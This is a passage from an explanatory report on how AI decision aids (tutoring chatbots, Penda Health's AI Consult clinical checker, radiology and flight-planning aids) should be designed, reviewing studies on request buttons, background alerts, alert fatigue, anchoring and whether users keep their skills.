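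The add-on HelpCoach rates each question before the student sends it. If the question is vague, HelpCoach suggests topics based on the student's code and chat history, along with kinds of help such as a hint, an example or a check of the student's work. The student can revise the question or skip the guidance. The prompts stop when the student's questions are specific enough, because prompts on every other message annoyed students in an earlier trial.

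Jin and colleagues tested HelpCoach on 40 university students. All of them had a short lesson on asking good questions, and half then used HelpCoach during two programming tasks. On the second task, 65% of that group's questions were specific, compared with 34% in the other group. These figures count only first drafts, written before HelpCoach had commented on them, so students were not just copying its suggestions.

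Both groups learned similar amounts on the day. A week later, the HelpCoach group was still 1.9 points above its original score on a six-question test, while the other group was 0.3 points above. Those figures come from the 30 students who returned, and more of the ten who didn't return were from the group without HelpCoach. The returning students also did a third task without HelpCoach. The former HelpCoach users still asked more specific questions (44% compared with 32%), but the difference was not statistically significant in such a small group. So it is unclear whether HelpCoach teaches people to ask good questions or helps only while it is switched on.

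The study excluded anyone who had sent fewer than three messages, so it provides little evidence about students who rarely ask for help. Before the experiment, the researchers had also adjusted the chatbot to follow each request more closely. That adjustment may be a necessary part of the remedy, since asking for only a hint does little good if the reply contains the solution.

### Delays and limits

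A delay keeps help available but gives people time to try first. Knowledge at Wharton recommends making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of requests per session. The chess experiment tested neither, and in the closest available test, a delay had the opposite of the intended effect.

*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment in which 334 university students had 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook before a test. One group had only the text, another could question an AI tutor throughout, and a third could do so only after ten minutes of reading. Students with continuous access scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the text-only group, while students who had to wait did not do significantly better than that group. The researchers had expected the delay to help,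 but students with continuous access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to wait, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.066).

Students with continuous access read for nearly six minutes on average before asking their first question, and asked more as time went on. Those who had to wait ten minutes asked a burst of questions as soon as the time was up. Fischer and colleagues think that students with continuous access could clear up each confusion as it arose, while the others accumulated questions. The students' own instincts were unreliable, since on average they thought a person should read for about 16 minutes before using the tutor.

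The tutor could do less of the work for its users than the chess aid could, which may be why this result looks like the opposite of the chess result. A chess player who reveals the best move has finished that problem, but a student who gets an explanation of a demand curve still has to understand and remember it for the test. The students also had only one session, which was too short to form a habit. The benefits appeared mainly among students who said they did not tend to procrastinate, which fits the finding that motivated chess players lost less.

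Ten minutes without a tutor is also different from a short wait on each question. The ten-minute wait holds up a student who gets stuck in the third minute, and it doesn't make anyone attempt the later pages before asking about them. A more direct approach would be to unlock the button for each case once the operator has entered their own answer, though none of these experiments tested that. Some operators would probably type anything to get past the lock, and it would need an override for emergencies, when even 30 seconds could matter.

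Stricter limits have drawbacks too. Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system, and other research in which students got around the restrictions when an unrestricted assistant was available. An operator with a phone can do the same. If the number of requests is capped, the operator may also have used them all before the case that needs one.

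### What a request button protects

A request button is a reasonable way to protect an operator's control. It also reduces how much wrong advice the operator sees, because someone who asks about a quarter of cases sees no advice on the rest. But operators tend to ask when they are unsure, which is when they are least able to tell whether the advice is right. The aid may also make most of its mistakes on difficult cases.

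People who rarely ask for help can also miss useful practice. A doctor who asks only about puzzling rashes still does most of the day's work unaided, but that work is practice at what they already do well, and they get help with the cases that would teach them something. In the chess experiment, requests did the most damage on that kind of problem. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of whether someone is keeping a skill. Recording how often the operator reached an answer before asking, and how often that answer was right, would be more informative.

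If operators make a serious attempt at a difficult case before asking the aid, asking may do little harm and could teach them a good deal, because the reply corrects a judgement they have already made. But the button for requesting advice can't make them attempt the case first, and it doesn't help operators who are confidently wrong and see no reason to ask.

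## Aids that check in the background when people fail to ask

Operators with an on-request aid can ask too often, but they can also fail to ask when they need help. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case involving Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at a clinic in Nairobi. Clinical officers see patients independently but have shorter training than doctors. Njeri examined a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. Then a box appeared on her screen with a suggestion to check his heart, because his heart rate was high. She heard a whooshing sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," Njeri said. An on-request aid would not have helped, because she had no reason to ask.

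Other operators know they could use help but have no time to ask. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, and a plant controller with several alarms sounding has even less time to stop, phrase a question and read the reply.

Penda Health, the company that runs the clinic, first built its aid, AI Consult, around a button. Clinicians clicked it in the patient's record, chose a type of feedback and got a reply from a language model. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians used this version in 22% of 258,106 visits over eight months in 2024, with use rising from 4% at the start to 47% at the end. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) puts use at about 60%.

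Clinicians told Obong'o's team that they might not press the aid's button when a case looked familiar. The researchers concluded that overconfidence undermines aids that people have to ask for. This is plausible, but they did not check whether clinicians made mistakes in the visits where they did not ask for help, and unreliable internet also made the aid harder to use. Penda later produced better evidence by running a new version on the notes of clinicians who could not see its output. By the software's own standards, about 40% of their visits ended with a serious concern that nobody had dealt with.

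### Automatic advice compared with advice on request

The classic evidence for automatic advice in medicine is *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas, 2005), which reviewed 70 randomised trials of systems that advised clinicians about individual patients. The review counted a system as successful if it significantly improved practice. Systems that gave advice automatically succeeded in 75% of cases, while those that clinicians had to consult never did. The confidence interval for the difference is wide, from 37 to 84 percentage points, but even the low end is large. Kawamoto and colleagues thought the main reason was that automatic advice saves clinicians the effort of looking for it.

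A later review, *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013), analysed 162 trials and found that automatic advice did not predict success. Both reviews mostly compared different systems in different trials, which could also have differed in the illness, the hospital or the quality of the advice.

*A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) included only trials that tested two versions of an aid against each other. Clinicians followed recommended practice more often when advice came automatically, by a median of 22 percentage points, but only three studies made this comparison and the reviewers had low certainty in the result. Clinicians probably do follow automatic advice more often, if only because more of them see it, but the size of the effect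 is unknown.

Following advice more often may not do patients much good. In *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) combined 122 trials and found that decision aids increased the share of patients receiving the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. In the 30 trials that reported suitable clinical results, the share of patients who reached targets such as healthy blood pressure rose by a median of only 0.3 percentage points. Adherence also doesn't measure skill, because a doctor who follows every reminder scores perfectly even if they would have forgotten every item without the reminders.

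### How a background checker works

Automatic advice can arrive before or after the operator decides. A background checker waits for the decision:

1. The operator decides and records the decision, such as a diagnosis or a drug order.
2. The software compares the decision with the other information it has about the case.
3. It estimates how likely the decision is to be wrong and how much harm could follow.
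4. If the estimate passes a threshold, it raises a flag and gives a reason. Otherwise it leaves the operator alone.
5. The operator changes the decision or keeps it.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case in which a clinician diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells. AI Consult flagged that the diagnosis did not account for the anaemia, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the record. The clinician had reached a diagnosis alone, and AI Consult corrected only what they had missed.

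The idea goes back to the critiquing systems of the 1980s. Perry Miller's program ATTENDING commented on an anaesthetist's own plan for a patient. Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe adapted ONCOCIN, which recommended cancer treatments, to critique doctors' plans in a similar way, because doctors disliked having to override its recommendations when they preferred their own treatment.

In 1999 Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues published a test of a critiquing system for blood banks. Before a transfusion, a technologist has to work out which antibodies in the patient's blood could attack the donor's cells, largely by ruling out candidates from a grid of test reactions. The technologists marked the grid on screen as they normally would on paper, and the software interrupted when a step looked wrong. Technologists who received these critiques made significantly fewer wrong identifications than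 those who used the same software with the critiques switched off. Because the software interrupted them as they worked, they could correct a slip before it affected the rest of the analysis.

A background checker breaks the rule that an aid should wait until the operator asks, but it may serve the rule's purpose, which is to keep the operator practicing, better than a help button does. The operator attempts every case, including the difficult ones they would otherwise have asked about, and gets feedback from the flags. This works only if the operator makes a serious attempt, and a clinician who expects a check can instead type the first diagnosis that comes to mind and see whether a flag appears.

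Saving the first attempt would help to reveal this. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used a suitable design at two clinics in Nigeria in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Doctors at the clinics assessed both plans without knowing which was which.

### The second version of AI Consult

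In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a background checker. When a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's model GPT-4o. The reply takes less than three seconds on average and has one of three colours. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a possible danger to the patient and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician has to acknowledge before going on but can still overrule.

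Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the checks right. It first ran them when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking it back. Checks that ran too early flagged notes only because they were unfinished. In one early version, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check of the half-written notes, which could produce another alert, and so on.

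Korom and colleagues, most of whom worked for Penda or OpenAI, studied the new version across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access. Independent doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the aid, then rated the notes from a random sample of visits. In the main period of about seven weeks, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That works out to diagnostic errors in roughly 29% of visits with the aid, compared with 35% without it, and treatment errors in roughly 50%, compared with 57%.

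The flags did not achieve this alone. During the first month, the reductions were only 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant. Clinicians with the aid left red alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues who couldn't see them. Penda then assigned respected colleagues to coach the clinicians with the aid, and showed each clinician how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. The study therefore tested the checker combined with a fair amount of management pressure to respond to it.

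The raters also saw only the notes, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write fuller ones. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the aid and 490 without it. Some of the apparent improvement may be better record-keeping, though that doesn't as easily explain why the raters also found fewer inappropriate prescriptions.

### Whether patients benefited

In Korom's study, staff phoned patients after eight days. Among those they reached, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the aid were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not significant. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assessed patients' health more thoroughly in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine*. They enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics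 and counted treatment failures within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and death.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the aid, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, one of which treated 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading without the unadjusted figures.

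The trial could reliably have detected only a very large benefit, halving the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Expert reviewers judged diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with the aid, but correct antibiotic use did not differ significantly. Some clinicians who worked without the aid in the trial may have used it in Korom's study, which ended four days before the trial began. If they had learned from it, the trial would understate the aid's effect.

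The checker seems to have improved what clinicians wrote down and probably some of what they did. Any effect on patients' health over two weeks was too small for this trial to detect.

### Too many alerts

Suppose that operators make 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong. The designer can set the checker to flag anything slightly doubtful or only decisions that are probably wrong:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
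|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions flagged | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Correct decisions flagged | 190 of 950 | 19 of 950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 19% | 61% |

The low threshold flags more errors, but four out of five of its flags are false alarms, and operators learn to dismiss them, a problem called alert fatigue. If operators act on only one in ten of its valid flags, they correct four or five errors, compared with 24 if they act on four in five of the valid flags under the high threshold. Roshanov and colleagues cite estimates that clinicians override as many as 96% of alerts, most often because the alerts are irrelevant, trivial or repeated. Even so, Kwan and colleagues found that designers had considered alert fatigue in only 17 of the 122 trials.

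In principle, a flag is worthwhile if the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do is greater than the harm done by interrupting, which includes making people less attentive to later flags. A pop-up may therefore be justified for a 5% chance of a fatal dose but not for a 50% chance of a missing detail in the notes. Penda made a similar judgement when clinicians were getting too many red alerts. It kept them for missing vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, but relaxed them for gaps in the patient's history.

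People may also ignore accurate alerts. In the *Nature Medicine* trial, which offered no special incentives to use the aid, experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20% of these cases, partly followed it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28%.

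One remedy is to make operators give a reason before they override an alert. Roshanov and colleagues found that systems with this requirement were much more likely to succeed, and Kwan and colleagues linked it to an extra gain of about five percentage points in recommended care. But Van de Velde and colleagues reviewed head-to-head trials and found that requiring a response made little or no difference.

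Insistent alerts can also do harm when they are wrong. Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial of an alert about prescribing a particular antibiotic together with warfarin, which prevents blood clots. Prescribers who saw the alert dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 13% when a pharmacist phoned them instead. The investigators stopped the trial early because the alert had inappropriately delayed treatment for four patients.

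### Silence and shared errors

Operators may take a checker's silence as approval, much as the students in Skitka's experiment missed events that their aid failed to announce. AI Consult shows a green tick instead of staying silent. Penda added the tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert was coming, but they could easily take it as approval. Njeri likes the aid partly for the reassurance that "you're doing okay".

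The tick was a weak guarantee. Korom and colleagues compared the last colour that the software gave a diagnosis or treatment with the independent doctors' ratings, including visits where the clinician couldn't see the colours:

| Final colour | Diagnoses with an error | Treatments with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

Errors were about half as common under green as under red. But a clinician who stopped thinking at the green tick would have left significant errors in one in five diagnoses and one in three treatments, as judged by the doctors. Those judgments were uncertain too, since two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. For the choice of tests, error rates were around 30% under all three colours.

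A checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the operator. If an operator gets 10% of cases wrong and the checker independently misses a tenth of those errors, 1% of cases go wrong unnoticed. If the two make so many of the same mistakes that the checker misses half of the errors, 5% of cases go wrong unnoticed.

A background aid can share a clinician's blind spots because it relies on the clinician's notes. If a clinician never asks about chest pain, the software can't take it into account. Korom's team reviewed 12 safety reports from the study period, and in three of them AI Consult could not have helped because the clinician hadn't recorded the necessary detail or the patient had left too early. In three others, it could have suggested something safer but didn't. One of these involved a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

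The decision that the software is supposed to check can also bias its advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the old button. The doctors found potentially harmful advice in 115. In the most serious cases, which they reviewed again, the model had often endorsed a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes.

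This may help explain why, in the same review, clinicians fully or partly followed 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones. The researchers did not establish why. A clinician who already has the wrong treatment in the notes can "follow" bad advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually requires a change of plan. If that is the reason, the figures reflect a preference for bad advice less than a tendency to stick with a first decision, which is easier when the aid recommends the same mistake.

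### Whether clinicians learned from the flags

Korom and colleagues also measured the share of visits in which the first check of any part came back red, before the clinician could respond. Over the study, this share fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the aid and stayed at 45–50% in the group without it. They concluded that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes.

The result is encouraging because clinicians who rely on a checker should become more careless in their first attempts, and these clinicians didn't. Some of the overall fall in red first checks may have happened without any learning, because an early flag can improve later decisions in the same visit. But that can't explain all of it, because the share also fell for the patient's history, which clinicians record near the start.

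What the clinicians learned is less clear. They may partly have learned to write notes that the software wouldn't flag, especially once Penda had started ranking people by their unresolved alerts. The count also includes only problems that the software can detect, so it could have fallen even if clinicians had become less careful about other problems, perhaps because they trusted the green tick.

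The improvement also happened while the aid was on. Clinicians who expect a red pop-up when vital signs are missing have a good reason to record them, and they lose that reason when the aid is removed. Their unaided work could then get worse, as the Polish endoscopists' work may have.

Penda could test this quite easily, because its software can check notes without showing the results. It could hide the flags from randomly chosen clinicians for a few weeks and count the problems in their notes. If the count stayed low, the clinicians would have learned something that lasts. If it rose above the count for clinicians who had never had the aid, they would have come to depend on it. Doctors would also need to rate some of the notes to find errors the software misses. During the test, Penda would have to keep showing alerts for the most dangerous problems or have someone else monitor them.

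The evidence so far suggests that clinicians learn from these aids, but it covers only 11 weeks. Obong'o and colleagues did not study dependence, and the *Nature Medicine* trial did not test how clinicians performed without the aid after using it. The trial paper warns that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode skill.

### Emergencies that leave no time for advice

A flag can prevent harm only if the operator has time to read it, think again and act. Suppose an aid needs one second to detect a problem, and the operator needs four seconds to understand the flag and three to respond. The whole process takes eight seconds, so the flag can prevent harm that is a minute away but not harm that is five seconds away. Asking the aid for help takes longer still, because the operator first has to realise that they need it.

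Checkers that read written records are also weaker in emergencies, because people tend to act before they write anything down. Even in ordinary visits, some Penda clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the advice came too late. Penda had to coach them to type as they went. The *Nature Medicine* trial excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation, so its results don't apply to the most urgent cases.

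When there are only seconds to respond, the designer has to choose between automatic action and a response that the operator has practised in advance. Automatic emergency brakes in cars act without waiting for the driver, and Bainbridge thought that reactor failures that develop within seconds also called for automatic action. Cockpit warnings to pull up when the ground is close rely on a practised response. The pilot isn't meant to weigh the warning as advice, and can respond in time only because the manoeuvre is familiar from training.

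## What the aid should say, and when

If the operator has time to read advice, the designer still has to choose when to show it and how much of the answer to include. Advice shown before the operator has thought about the case can shape all their later thinking about it, but advice shown later may have no effect. An operator who gets a complete answer only has to accept or reject it, whereas one who gets a hint still has to solve most of the problem.

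### The pull of the first answer

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their judgement towards the first answer they see. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. A decision aid's answer is more relevant than a wheel spin, so moving towards it is often sensible. But operators may also move towards wrong answers, or stop looking at evidence they would otherwise have examined.

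In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had 30 airline pilots reroute flights around bad weather in the same four cases, with ten pilots using each of three programs. The first program calculated the fuel and arrival time for routes that pilots sketched on a map. The second could also propose a route if the pilot asked for one and set limits on turbulence and rain. The third also showed a proposal as soon as the case began.

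In the first case, several routes north of a storm were reasonable. Nine of the ten pilots in each group that could get a proposal flew the computer's route, compared with two of the ten who could only sketch their own routes. Six of the sketchers stayed further from the storm. They had to choose each leg of the route, so they zoomed in on the point where the shortest path turned close to the forecast storm, and some wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the proposed route on a national map, where it seemed fine.

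For the third case, the researchers picked weather that the program handled badly. It treated forecasts as certain and proposed flying between two severe thunderstorms. Four of the pilots who saw this route at the start chose it, as did three of those who could ask for a route and one of the sketchers. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report to NASA on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. The ratio is accurate, but with groups of ten, a difference of four pilots to one could easily be chance.

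Nine of the ten pilots who saw the computer's bad route at the start still worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups. But several of them rejected the alternative because of moderate turbulence near its end, then went back to the computer's route without judging it as strictly. An early suggestion can become the default that operators return to whenever they find a fault in an alternative.

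Sketching caused problems too. In the second case the computer's route was good, but four of the ten sketchers went the other way round the storm, into headwinds. Their route took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Three of the sketchers had never looked at the winds. The three programs differed in how much help they gave as well as when they gave it, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of order.

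### Deciding before seeing the advice

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) varied only when radiologists saw an AI system's results. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's results alongside the X-ray. The other eight saw the results only after entering a provisional diagnosis, which they could then change.

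The AI gave each finding a confidence score and put a red triangle beside those that scored 60% or more. A finding that scores 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one that scores 59%, so any large difference in how radiologists treated the two must come mostly from the triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 48% of the findings just above the 60% cutoff and 20% of those just below it. For those who decided first and then saw the AI's results, the figures were 40% and 25%, so the triangle had about half as much influence.

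The pull was weak for findings that needed urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, the two groups reported it about equally often (67% and 65%), compared with 76% and 65% for other flagged findings. The researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing the results, but experts may plausibly think harder about dangerous findings.

Deciding first made little difference to overall accuracy, which was 90%, compared with 91% for the group that saw the AI's results from the start. The AI alone scored 94%. On the findings that radiologists were most likely to agree about, the order seemed to matter in opposite ways depending on whether the AI was right:

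| | AI shown from the start | Radiologist decides first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, showing people the AI's results from the start leads to better decisions whenever the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, as almost any aid worth installing would be. The main reasons to have people decide before they see the results are therefore to give them practice, or to guard against the aid's errors where those would do unusual harm.

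Radiologists who decided first also made very little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements and kept their own view in about 95% of the cases where the AI disagreed. They had apparently anchored on their first answer. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. An operator who works this way gets plenty of practice but little correction. A background checker also lets the operator decide first, but its flags may make a disagreement harder to ignore.

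A shopping experiment suggests that the effect of order depends on what people see. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to imagine buying four products for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading an AI summary of customer reviews, and a third time after reading four of the reviews. Half the design reversed the last two steps. The summary moved people's opinion by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, but only about 0.4 when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

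Anchoring is one explanation. Another is that a summary adds little once someone has read the reviews, whereas reviews add detail to a summary. Either way, people who saw a misleading summary first could still correct their opinion by reading the evidence. That is encouraging, but everyone in the experiment was given the reviews. An operator who is satisfied with the summary may not open the evidence, and Manzey's students often opened it without taking it in.

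Participants were also poor judges of what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had moved their ratings more. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5%. Asking operators whether an aid influences them too much is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

### Four ways to help with one scan

Suppose a doctor finds a small spot, called a nodule, on a scan of a smoker's lungs. It could be an early cancer or a harmless scar. An aid could give four kinds of help:

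| Form of help | What the aid shows | What is left for the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | This is probably cancer. Arrange a biopsy. | Accept or reject the answer |
| Hint | Compare this with the scan from two years ago. | Notice that the nodule has grown, work out what that means and decide |
| Explanation without a recommendation | The nodule has grown by 2 mm and has a spiky edge. Both are more common in cancers than in scars. | Weigh these facts with the rest of the case and decide |
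| Evidence for and against | The doctor suggests a scar. For: the patient once had tuberculosis, which often scars this part of the lung. Against: the nodule has grown and its edge is spiky. | Propose a diagnosis, weigh the evidence, consider alternatives and decide |

The doctor can make a first attempt before the aid offers any of these. A doctor who writes "scar" and then reads "probably cancer" has at least practised the diagnosis, but won't know which fact they overlooked unless the aid gives its reasons and they read them.

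The four forms also fail in different ways. If the full answer is wrong, the doctor has to find the reasons against it without help. A wrong hint usually wastes a minute. A misleading explanation or list of evidence is harder to resist, because every statement in it may be true even though it leaves out the important one.

### Answers and hints in a maths class

The best evidence on full answers and hints comes from a high school in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) tested two chatbots with nearly 1,000 pupils. Two of the researchers also ran the chess experiment. In autumn 2023, about fifty classes each had four 90-minute sessions, which covered around 15% of the term's maths. In each one, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised problems, and then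 they took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some pupils had only their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and told to help with the problem. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with much longer instructions. It had to ask pupils for their work so far, start with as little information as possible and never give the full solution. It also had the correct answer to each problem and a teachers' list of common mistakes. The working-paper version, Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes both chatbots' instructions.

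| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than with books alone. On the exam, pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% below those who had practised without AI, though the size of that loss is uncertain (95% confidence interval roughly 3% to 30%). Pupils who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

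Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had mostly copied GPT Base's answers without following them. GPT Base solved the problems correctly only 51% of the time, but its logical errors lowered pupils' practice scores without detectably affecting their answers to the matching exam problems, which suggests that pupils weren't learning wrong methods from it. Pupils also missed arithmetic slips that they should have been able to spot, and their most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" A present-day model would make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which would raise the practice scores of pupils who copy but probably wouldn't teach them more.

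GPT Tutor prevented the loss, but pupils who used it did no better on the exam than pupils with a textbook, even though their practice scores had more than doubled. They believed they had done better, and the GPT Base pupils did not notice that they had done worse. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, quotes Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, as saying that the tutor used "fairly simple prompt engineering". A better tutor might produce a gain.

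The exam came straight after the practice, so nobody knows how long the loss lasted. Teachers had also given GPT Tutor the right answers, an advantage few decision aids have. An aid that helps a doctor with a new scan has to work out the diagnosis before it can give a useful hint, and that diagnosis may be wrong.

People can learn from a full answer when it lays out the steps. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (274 participants), worked solutions from ChatGPT led to learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who had no help. The Turkish pupils could have asked for steps too, but they had a grade to earn, and asking for just the answer was easier.

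Workers may also learn from complete suggestions when they see the results. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies during live chats. The assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average, and agents kept some of the gain during outages. Tsipursky suggests that agents learned because they could revise a suggestion, see how the customer reacted and use what worked on the next case. By contrast, a doctor who accepts an aid's suggestion of "probably cancer" may wait weeks for the biopsy result, and may never connect it with the features of the scan.

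### Explanations and evidence without a recommendation

Designers often add an explanation to a recommendation, hoping people will learn from it or notice when the recommendation is wrong. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina tested whether people learn incidentally, that is, while trying to do something else. In three experiments, people made choices about nutrition with help from a simulated AI system.

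In the first experiment, people saw a recommendation and an explanation before they chose. They made better choices than people without help, but learned nothing measurable. In the second, they chose first and then saw the recommendation and explanation, with the same result. In the third, they saw only the explanation and had to work out what to choose themselves. They made better choices and also learned.

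In the second experiment, making people answer first did not lead them to learn from the advice that followed, perhaps because they could just check whether the AI agreed with them. Removing the recommendation gave them a reason to read the explanation, since they had to think about it to use it. But choosing a healthier meal is much easier than reading a scan, and a novice who is told that a nodule has a spiky edge may not know what that implies.

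Tim Miller went further in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), arguing that an aid that starts with a recommendation leaves people to react to the machine's idea, when experts normally form and test their own. Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the operator suggests a possible answer and the aid gives evidence for and against it without recommending an answer. The doctor with the lung scan would ask about a scar, then about cancer, and compare the evidence for and against each.

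The paper reports no experiment, but Thao Le, Miller and others tested a version of the idea in 2024. People who received evidence for and against their hypotheses made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received recommendations. They were also slightly more likely to reject the AI when it was right, much like the radiologists who decided first.

Evaluative AI is probably the form of aid that leaves the most thinking to an expert, but it is less neutral than it looks. If the aid lists five facts in favour of cancer and one against, the doctor can count them and treat the result as a recommendation. It also depends on the operator thinking of the right possibility. Njeri, the clinical officer in Nairobi, would not have asked for evidence about a heart defect, because she thought the baby had a cold. An aid could add a few diagnoses that the operator has not mentioned,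 but it would then be doing some of the recalling for them.

### Giving less help where there is more to learn

A designer doesn't have to give the same form of help on every case. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, developed an algorithm that steers learners towards situations they are ready to learn from. It is for systems that share control of a vehicle with a person, so it goes beyond giving advice, but the method could apply to decisions too. In outline, it works like this:

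1. The system collects attempts by learners, some with help and some without.
2. For each situation, it estimates how well learners do with help and subtracts how well they do alone. The result is the situation's "learnability". It is low if learners already manage alone or if they fail even with help.
3. From the learner's current position, the system generates several possible ways to continue.
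4. It scores each one by combining average learnability with expected performance, and steers towards the best.
5. It reduces its share of control where learnability is high, so that the learner does more of the work there.

Suppose learnability and performance both run from 0 to 1 and count equally. A path with a learnability of 0.8 and a performance of 0.5 scores 0.65, while an easier path with a learnability of 0.3 and a performance of 0.9 scores 0.60. If the system normally has 80% of the control, a situation with a learnability of 0.8 reduces its share to 16%, because 80% × (1 − 0.8) = 16%. The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that people learn most from tasks they can do with help but not yet alone.

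Srivastava and colleagues tested the algorithm on 60 people in a driving simulator. Half of them drove two laps of a racetrack alone, then two practice laps, then two more alone. People who practised with the algorithm improved their lap times about five times as much as people who practised with ordinary shared control, in which the computer blends its steering with the driver's. People who practised with no help improved even more, but they had more than twice as many collisions during practice, and their driving became less smooth and less like an expert's than that of people who had used the algorithm.

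The other half learned to park. The reported gains were up to seven times those from ordinary shared control, but that figure comes from parking at an angle people had not practised. The differences were less clear at the familiar angle. Only ten people used each method on each task, and the sessions lasted about an hour.

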